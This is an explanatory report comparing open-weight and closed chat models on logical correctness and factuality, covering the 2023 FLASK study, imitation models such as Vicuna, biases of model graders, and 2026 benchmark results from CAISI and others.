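# Open and Closed Chat Models Compared on Reasoning and Factual Accuracy, and What the Gap Means for Safety Evaluation

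## What are open and closed models, and what do logical correctness and factuality mean?

A chat model is a computer program that takes a message in ordinary language and writes a reply. Chat models power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. A closed, or proprietary, model stays on the developer's own computers, and the developer sells access through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). The best closed models usually score higher on tests than the best open-weight ones, which tend to reach the same scores some months later. That delay matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, whereas it can switch off a closed one.

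### Weights and access

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns the tokens of a message into numbers and combines them with a very long list of stored numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The stored numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, and nearly all of the model's ability lies in them. The code that does the arithmetic is short by comparison.

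Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones need far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are used in any one calculation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill 2.8 terabytes. Even for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary desktop computer holds in memory. Many users therefore rent open-weight models from a hosting company. This can help the developer too. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explained that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity,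 and that publishing the weights would let other organisations carry some of the load.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) covers the differences between open and closed models that matter to researchers. A downloaded model stays the same, whereas a closed one can change under the same name or disappear. In 2023, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers moved by as much as 60% between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

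A downloaded model also runs on its own, while a customer using a chat window reaches a larger system that may add hidden instructions to the message, search the web, or filter the reply. An outsider who sees a good answer cannot tell which part of that system was responsible for it. Someone who has the weights can also read the full list of probabilities behind each token, which helps in judging how confident the model is, and can inspect the model's internal calculations as it runs. Still, Michaelov and colleagues accept that a closed model is adequate for proving that some AI system can do a given thing.

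The owner can also change the model. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download Amazon's open-weight model Ergo from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and train it further on their own data. Some companies sell limited further training of their closed models, but they run it on their own machines and set the rules.

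A developer that keeps a model's weights private can put different safeguards around the same model for different users. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and reserves Mythos for organisations that apply and pass a check. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control, because filters on its own servers do not apply to copies run elsewhere. For this reason, Meta gave its open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, extra safety training, and it still recommends that users add guardrails.

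Open-weight is not the same as open-source. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its training code and training data too, so that others can study how the developer made it and, with enough computing power, make it again. The OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI are an example. Many writers use the words loosely, and the licence often matters as much as the files. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists the conditions that Meta attached to Muse Spark Open:

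- products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse";
- companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement;
- every user accepts a policy on permitted uses.

The same conditions apply to the model's outputs. The use policy alone means the model does not meet the standards of open-source software. Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, also wrote their own licences instead of adopting a standard one.

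### How developers train a chat model

Developers train chat models in stages. In pretraining, the developer gradually adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a vast body of text. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests and good replies, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. In reasoning training, the model writes out long reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

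Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training", and they can use it to improve a model a good deal without repeating pretraining. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including practice on hundreds of kinds of task, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The score on the company's in-house test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Because scores can change between versions, results labeled only "Kimi" or "Claude" are hard to compare.

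### Logical correctness and factuality

Both names come from a 2023 scheme that grades a model's answers on twelve separate skills.

Logical correctness is whether the final answer is right on a question that has one correct answer. For example, a word problem might ask how many rolls are left if a baker makes 48, sells three quarters of them in the morning, and sells half of the rest in the afternoon. Twelve remain after the morning and six after the afternoon, so the answer is 6. The question contains everything needed to solve it. Because the definition covers only the final answer, a model that reaches 6 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same mark as one whose working is sound.

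Factuality is whether a response's statements about the world are true. For example, Denmark signed the Treaty of Kiel, which gave Norway to Sweden, on 14 January 1814. A model can't work out that date by reasoning, so it must either have learned it in training or look it up. A long reply may contain dozens of such statements, some true and some false, so factuality is often a matter of degree, whereas an answer to the baker's problem is either right or wrong.

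A model that lacks the date can abstain, by declining to answer or admitting that it does not know, or it can give a plausible date anyway. This choice hardly arises with the rolls. A false statement that a model presents as true is a hallucination. The hallucination rate is defined more narrowly than its name suggests. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

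Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two models each face 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 75%, because it gave a wrong answer to 30 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. Model B gets 45 right and 11 wrong, and abstains on 44, so its rate is 20% (11 of 55). Model A has the higher accuracy, but when Model B answers, it is right 80% of the time, against 67% for Model A. Which model counts as more factual depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

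Reasoning and recall can fail separately. For example, a model might be asked how many years passed between the Treaty of Kiel and the end of the union of Norway and Sweden in 1905. The treaty was signed in 1814, so the answer is 91. A model that misdates the treaty to 1824 but subtracts correctly will say 81, which is valid reasoning from a false premise. Another model may recall the correct date, make a mistake in the subtraction, and also say 81. The final answer doesn't reveal which error occurred, though the first model needs correct facts and the second needs better arithmetic. A clean test of reasoning therefore supplies every fact the question requires, and a clean test of factuality asks for one fact at a time. Most questions people ask chat models require both skills.

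Tools can improve a model's answers without any change in its weights. A calculator raises a system's arithmetic score, and a search engine can supply the date of a treaty. A result for a model with web search is therefore a result for the whole system.

### Benchmarks, grading and repeated trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For the baker's problem, a short script can compare the model's number with 6. For a programming task, the grader runs the code. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has models carry out jobs on a computer's command line and grades them with strict tests written for each task. Open-ended work is harder to grade. A person, or often another model, marks the answer against a list of criteria, and the marks depend partly on the marker. Even a date can call for judgement. A benchmark's designers have to decide whether "early 1814"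 is right, partly right or wrong, and if the designers of two benchmarks decide differently, the same model will get different scores.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Developers seldom run models so that they always choose the most probable token at each step, as Michaelov and colleagues point out. Usually the program draws tokens at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. One run of a benchmark is therefore only a sample of the answers a model could give. If a model's long-run success rate on some kind of question is 80%, chance alone will push its score on 100 such questions below 76 or above 84 about a quarter of the time. Small differences between published results are common. Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Amazon (2026) reports 63.3% for the same model and benchmark. Either chance or some detail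 of the set-up could explain the difference.

Averaging over several runs reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show how dependable a model is. Suppose two models both average 80% on 100 questions. The first always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each question on every attempt. If each question is asked five times, the first model gets 80 questions right on all five attempts, but the second gets only about 33, because 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. Evaluators need repeated trials to tell the two apart, and a user who wants to rely on an answer would much prefer the first model, which always fails on the same questions.

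### The leading models in December 2026

Three American companies lead in closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared overall scores on 3 December and ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available closed models. OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company recommends for the hardest projects (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). At launch, the strongest model in Google's Gemini 4 family was Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced in October and later opened to developers and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The cheaper Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November.

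Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, and Amazon Ergo led the American ones. Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, makes GLM-5.3. Meta's Muse Spark Open ranks lower now than it did at its release. In October Lambert judged it the strongest American open-weight model by some distance, but in Amazon's tests both Ergo and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, beat it on all seven coding benchmarks.

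| Model | Kind | Maker | Public since (2026) | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | Anthropic, US | 9 November | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | OpenAI, US | 17 November | Willison |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | Google, US | 10 November | Kavukcuoglu |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November (weights) | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Z.ai, China | 28 August (weights) | KIberblick |
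| Amazon Ergo | Open-weight | Amazon, US | 1 December | Amazon |
| Muse Spark Open | Open-weight | Meta, US | Mid-October | Lambert |

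## What did the first skill-by-skill comparison find in 2023?

The main result of *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was that small open-weight models could write much like ChatGPT but reasoned far less well and got more facts wrong. The terms "logical correctness" and "factuality" come from the FLASK scheme. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, released it in July 2023 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Its results undercut a popular idea in spring 2023 that a cheap model trained on ChatGPT's answers could almost replace ChatGPT.

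### Claims of near parity

Meta announced the LLaMA family of language models in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. LLaMA had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, so on its own it made a poor chatbot. Outside groups cheaply added instruction tuning by collecting ChatGPT's replies and training LLaMA to imitate them.

The best-known imitation was Vicuna, which a group of university researchers called LMSYS released on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) put the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter version at about $300. LMSYS trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted ChatGPT transcripts. It then gave Vicuna and ChatGPT the same 80 questions and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, mark each answer out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS advertised "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the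 announcement's title and used the asterisk to add a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It also warned that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics and might get facts wrong, and that GPT-4 was not very good at marking code and mathematics.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *WizardLM*, used ChatGPT to rewrite simple instructions into harder ones and answer them, then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the results. Their skill-by-skill comparison covered only this model, WizardLM, and ChatGPT. When GPT-4 marked the answers, WizardLM averaged 78% of ChatGPT's score across 29 skills and exceeded 90% on 17 of them, but it struggled with code, mathematics and reasoning. On the hardest questions, GPT-4 scored ChatGPT higher, while human annotators preferred WizardLM's answer 42.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 35.0%. Xu and colleagues attributed this disagreement partly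 to people's liking for tidy, vivid formatting.

In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau. Sernau argued that the best open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that Google could not win a race against them. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, and Sernau himself called LMSYS's evaluation method suspect.

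### How FLASK scores an answer

An overall mark can hide a wrong sum behind good prose. Ye and colleagues therefore marked twelve skills, which they grouped under four abilities:

- **Logical thinking:** logical correctness, logical robustness (the reasoning has no contradictions and covers unusual cases) and logical efficiency (it has no needless steps).
- **Background knowledge:** factuality and commonsense understanding.
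- **Problem handling:** comprehension of the request, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition (awareness of one's own limits).
- **User alignment:** readability, conciseness and harmlessness.

The researchers gathered 1,740 instructions from 122 existing datasets, or 1,700 from 120 according to their appendix. The instructions included school mathematics, programming exercises, questions about company finances and requests for haiku. The researchers paired each instruction with a reference answer, using GPT-4's response where the dataset had none.

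GPT-4 then chose the three skills that mattered most for each instruction. Without that limit, a skill such as readability would have applied to nearly everything, including logic puzzles that don't need good prose. Answers to the baker's problem might get scores for logical correctness, logical efficiency and comprehension, while answers to a question about the Treaty of Kiel would get one for factuality. Human labellers checked the choices on 200 instructions and accepted 95% of them.

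To mark each answer, GPT-4 received the instruction, the reference answer, the model's answer and a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5. For logical correctness, a 1 means the final answer is completely wrong, a 4 means it has minor errors that are easy to fix, and a 5 means it is fully accurate. GPT-4 had to write out its reasons before giving the three marks. A model's score on a skill is its average mark over the instructions that call for that skill.

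Each marking cost about $0.06 and took two seconds with GPT-4, compared with $1.30 and more than four minutes with a person. As a check, ten KAIST students marked four models' answers to 200 of the instructions, with three students assigned to each instruction.

### The scores

The main comparison set Vicuna and WizardLM against GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The project page, KAIST's *FLASK* (2023), lists the 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and WizardLM, so this WizardLM was nearly twice the size of the one Xu and colleagues tested in April. The table gives average scores out of 5 from Ye and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the grader.

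| Skill | Vicuna 13B | WizardLM 13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5's lead over Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | 2.26 | 2.41 | 3.94 | 1.68 |
| Logical correctness | 2.57 | 2.70 | 3.77 | 1.20 |
| Logical efficiency | 2.85 | 2.97 | 4.26 | 1.41 |
| Factuality | 3.37 | 3.38 | 3.90 | 0.53 |
| Commonsense understanding | 3.48 | 3.55 | 4.13 | 0.65 |
| Comprehension | 3.54 | 3.62 | 3.98 | 0.44 |
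| Insightfulness | 3.03 | 3.04 | 3.28 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 3.44 | 3.41 | 3.79 | 0.35 |
| Metacognition | 3.45 | 3.88 | 3.77 | 0.32 |
| Readability | 4.65 | 4.72 | 4.86 | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 4.36 | 4.45 | 4.56 | 0.20 |
| Harmlessness | 4.50 | 4.81 | 4.90 | 0.40 |

The open models nearly matched GPT-3.5 on readability and conciseness, and WizardLM slightly beat it on metacognition. The open models trailed by more than a point on the three logical skills. The gap on factuality was in between. Vicuna clearly trailed there, by 0.53 points, but that was less than half its deficit on logical correctness and not much larger than its deficit on comprehension.

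Each skill has its own rubric, and a point on one may not equal a point on another, so the scores don't show that the open models were twice as far behind in logic as in facts.

Doing well on metacognition also doesn't show that a model abstains when it lacks an ordinary fact. For that skill, Ye and colleagues concentrated on questions about the future and questions that no text-only program could answer from experience, such as whether it likes the taste of pizza. A model can learn to decline such questions by copying ChatGPT's manner.

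Ye and colleagues also picked out 89 instructions that call for expert knowledge, including advanced mathematics problems and chess positions where the task is to find checkmate. The next table gives scores on the full set and this hard set. Tülu 65B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, from Meta, were the largest open-weight models in the test. Bard was Google's chatbot at the time.

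| Model | Logical correctness, full set | Logical correctness, hard set | Factuality, full set | Factuality, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B (open) | 2.57 | 1.22 | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| WizardLM 13B (open) | 2.70 | 1.46 | 3.38 | 2.44 |
| Tülu 65B (open) | 3.09 | 1.78 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat 70B (open) | 2.90 | 1.78 | 3.59 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 3.77 | 2.30 | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| Bard (closed) | 3.48 | 1.70 | 3.76 | 2.96 |
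| Claude 1.0 (closed) | 3.66 | 2.22 | 3.88 | 3.12 |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 4.22 | 3.00 | 4.22 | 3.40 |

On the full set, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 1.13 points on logical correctness and 0.63 on factuality. Both gaps may be too high because GPT-4 marked its own answers. On the hard set, GPT-4 averaged only 3.00 for logical correctness, and Vicuna was close to the minimum of 1. Bard dropped just below the two large open models, but that ordering is weak evidence because 89 instructions with three skills each give an average of about 22 answers per skill.

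### How reliable were GPT-4's marks?

Ye and colleagues compared GPT-4's marks with the students' by rank correlation, which is 1 when two markers put all the answers in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.680 with the skill rubrics, only slightly higher than the 0.641 when GPT-4 gave a single overall mark. Removing the reference answer made a much larger difference, lowering the correlation to 0.516.

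Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had already found that GPT-4 could grade badly without a reference solution. They showed it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With a reference solution, it did so in 3 trials. Some of these mistakes were on elementary problems that GPT-4 solved when asked directly, apparently because the wrong answer misled it. GPT-4 did better on open-ended questions, agreeing with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

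FLASK's scores depended heavily on its reference answers, some of which GPT-4 had written. An error in one of those answers could lower the score of a model that got the question right.

The students disagreed among themselves as well. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they reached 0.730 for logical correctness, 0.424 for factuality and 0.089 for readability. Factuality is harder to mark than logical correctness because judging a paragraph of claims about the world takes knowledge that the marker may not have, whereas comparing a final answer with a reference is fairly mechanical. The large gap in logic is thus the best-supported part of FLASK's result. The near tie on readability is among the weakest, since almost every model scored above 4.5 and the students hardly agreed on the scores.

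GPT-4 also had biases as a grader, including one towards length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list that added no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. In FLASK, models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher on completeness (a correlation of 0.737), partly because a complete answer has to cover more. Length was less correlated with factuality (0.395) and only weakly correlated with logical correctness (0.147).

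GPT-4 was also biased towards writing that resembled its own. On some skills, it ranked GPT-3.5 ahead of Bard where the students did not. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, though they had too little data to be sure that self-preference was the reason.

Vicuna and WizardLM may have benefited from the same bias, because they had learned to write from an OpenAI model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect with later models in *Preference Leakage*. They trained one copy of a small model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5, then had both larger models judge the copies against each other. Each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers. With Mistral-7B as the small model, a copy's win rate under the judge it had learned from was on average 24% above its mean win rate across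 the two judges. The effect nearly disappeared when GPT-4o was paired with LLaMA 3.3. It was strongest for the smallest student models and on the more subjective questions. If something similar happened in FLASK, GPT-4 scored Vicuna and WizardLM too highly, most of all on skills such as readability. A bias towards GPT-3.5's style would have favoured GPT-3.5 over them instead, and FLASK's data cannot separate the two effects.

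The result also depended on the grader. When Claude graded the answers, Vicuna and similar models closed much of the gap in logic and factuality. Ye and colleagues preferred GPT-4's marks because Claude's had a correlation of only 0.432 with the students' and Claude was itself weaker at those skills. The best reason to agree with them is that the students also placed Vicuna and Alpaca, an earlier imitation model, well behind GPT-3.5 and Bard on logic and background knowledge.

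### Was the problem openness, size or the teacher?

The open models in the main comparison had 13 billion parameters. OpenAI has never published the size of ChatGPT's model, but MBZUAI's *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, an announcement from one of the universities behind Vicuna, cited estimates from several hundred billion to more than a trillion. Comparing open with closed models therefore probably also meant comparing small models with very large ones, and the scores alone cannot show whether openness or size made the difference.

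Ye and colleagues could compare sizes within one model family because Tülu came in versions of 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. Logical robustness, correctness and efficiency rose quickly as the models grew. Readability, harmlessness and metacognition rose slowly, and metacognition had nearly levelled off at 7 billion. Small models could already do the things on which Vicuna had matched ChatGPT, while the skills Vicuna lacked improved most with size.

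The 65-billion-parameter Tülu model still scored only 3.09 on logical correctness, against GPT-3.5's 3.77. The larger Tülu models came closer to GPT-3.5 on questions of everyday knowledge, but the gap widened as the questions got harder. GPT-3.5 may have been several times larger than even the largest of these models, so size could still explain the remaining gap.

Training on a better model's answers did not close the gap either. Alpaca had been trained on answers from InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. GPT4-Alpaca, a version trained on GPT-4's answers, beat Alpaca on all twelve skills but still scored below GPT-3.5 on all of them, although GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5. Ye and colleagues concluded that a stronger base model would help more than better training answers.

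Further training on human preferences did not solve the problem either. StableVicuna, a version of Vicuna trained this way, scored higher than Vicuna on logical correctness in the same comparison (2.61 against 2.52) but lower on factuality (3.17 against 3.39). Ye and colleagues suspected that the data for the extra training were of poorer quality.

### Copying the style without the facts

Two months before FLASK, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues had tested imitation more directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, each on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of this output came from ShareGPT, and the rest came from a public research collection and ChatGPT bots on Discord.

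Then 71 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues were surprised at first by how good the answers seemed. But on tests with known answers, the models trained on this broad mix did no better than the LLaMA they started from, and sometimes worse.

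The problem is clearest on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The table gives scores before imitation, after training on the broad mix, and after training on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test.

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation of this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

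Meanwhile, the imitation models' style became almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation model with the most training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one answer about two machine learning methods, the imitation model wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely inaccurate.

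Gudibande and colleagues' explanation was that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and a little training afterwards mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. Training a model to state facts it never learned may even teach it to guess.

The 13-billion-parameter model's rise from 20 to 27 is some evidence against the claim that imitation transfers only style. Training on targeted examples closed nearly two thirds of the model's gap with ChatGPT on one narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one ability is feasible, but that copying all of ChatGPT's abilities would take an enormous and far more varied collection of answers. However, the test gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, and conversational training encourages longer replies. Some of the fall after broad imitation, and some of the gain after targeted imitation, could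 therefore reflect the format of the answers rather than what the model knew.

Gudibande and colleagues also cautioned that ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap. They noted that they had tried only direct copying, and that a developer could use ChatGPT in other ways, such as to give feedback during reinforcement learning.

When GPT-4 graded responses for Gudibande and colleagues, its overall preferences followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. In FLASK, however, it detected the weakness in facts and logic. This is most likely because GPT-4 had a reference answer and scored correctness separately, so fluent prose had less influence on the mark.

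### What no longer describes current models

The scores in both studies describe models from 2023. Open-weight models are no longer necessarily small: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is forty times the size of the largest one in FLASK. Training has also changed. Vicuna and WizardLM were other developers' base models, lightly fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Moonshot and other leading open-weight developers now post-train their models extensively, and outputs from stronger models are at most one of several inputs.

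None of the open models in FLASK had been through the kind of reasoning training that developers now use, so their very low logic scores describe only models without it. GPT-4's difficulty with the hard set is also an outdated measure of what the best closed models can do. FLASK tested only single requests in English, with no images or long tasks.

The graders have changed as well. In 2023, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five newer graders, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found almost no effect of order. Three of the five still favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. The largest remaining bias was towards formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs of answers with the same content,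 four of the five graders chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people.

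## How do open and closed models compare on reasoning?

On school mathematics contests and multiple-choice science questions, the best open-weight models of 2026 score nearly as high as the best closed ones. The large gap in logical correctness that Ye and colleagues measured in 2023 no longer appears on these tests. Open-weight models still do much worse than closed ones on unfamiliar puzzles and research mathematics. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new research problems, and a system built on the open-weight Kimi K3 solved none.

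### How evaluators score reasoning

The easiest way to test reasoning is to check only the final answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. In the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest for school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is similar but has much harder mathematics problems, the hardest of which make up Tier 4.

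Some of these tests also require knowledge. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) classed GPQA Diamond as mainly a knowledge test. Puzzle tests are designed to avoid relying on knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, a model is shown a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. SimpleBench consists of trick questions about everyday situations.

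Proofs are harder to mark than numerical answers because the marker has to check every step, but many research problems have no final number to check. Human experts can check a proof, or the model can write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a test that uses Lean. An AI system has to prove or disprove each of 68 problems within a fixed budget. The problems are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and were unsolved in August 2026.

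### Scores on five tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that runs the same tests on open and closed models. The table draws on its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from First Proof (2026), a non-profit project that tests AI on research mathematics.

| Test | Best open-weight model tested | Best public closed model tested | Tester and date |
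|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 | GLM-5.2, 98.6% | GPT-5.5, 100% | CAISI, July 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | GLM-5.2, 91.4% | GPT-5.5, 95.5% | CAISI, July 2026 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad questions) | GLM-5.2, 74.5% | Claude Opus 4.8, 79.5% | CAISI, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 46% | GPT-5.5, 79% | CAISI, May 2026 |
| First Proof, third batch | Kimi K3, 0 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, 7 of 10 | First Proof, October 2026 |

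CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers, with the developers' recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning. It accessed the closed models through their APIs. To check its set-up, it reproduced the developers' own GPQA Diamond scores. The table does not include Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, which led their groups in December, because they came out after these tests.

### Tests that no longer separate the two groups

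CAISI's three mathematics contests are saturated, meaning the leading models get nearly everything right. The 1.4-point gap on the OTIS contest is less than half a question out of 30. On the 58-problem Stanford contest (SMT), GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%. The wording of the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the contests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

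GPQA Diamond is also close to saturated. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 and 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5. Chance could explain the gap with GPT-5.5, since the standard errors were 2.0 points for GLM-5.2 and 1.5 for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does not include GPQA Diamond among the ten tests in the October index on its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page.

Tests have become too easy for new models before. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) scored models from each period on the tests that were popular then, with the period's best result set to 100. On four tests from 2023, including school word problems, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5. But OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early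 model with reasoning training, that September, and the old tests were too easy for it. On a harder set, the open-weight DeepSeek R1 started 12.1 points behind. Near-equal scores on an old test show that open-weight models have learned to do the tasks on that test, but evaluators need a harder test to look for any remaining lead.

Closed models still led open ones on FrontierMath in July 2026. Preliminary results from Epoch AI placed Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model then seven months old, according to scaling01. Moonshot's launch results did not show this weakness. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, but 24 of the tests measured vision or multi-step work with tools, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test in the full set.

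FrontierMath may not stay useful for long. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-6 Astra in September solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily score 100%, since other models may have solved some of the problems it gets wrong.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI chose the nine tests in advance, so it could not pick them to suit a result. They covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

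CAISI counted two of the nine benchmarks as held out, meaning developers could not have trained on the questions. One was PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, although a few outside parties may have seen them. The table gives the scores for everything except cybersecurity and one public coding test.

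| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

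DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but trailed it by 17 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI averaged the ARC-AGI-2 scores over tasks, which is not how the ARC Prize Foundation calculates official scores, so CAISI's figures for that test can be compared with one another but not with the official leaderboard.

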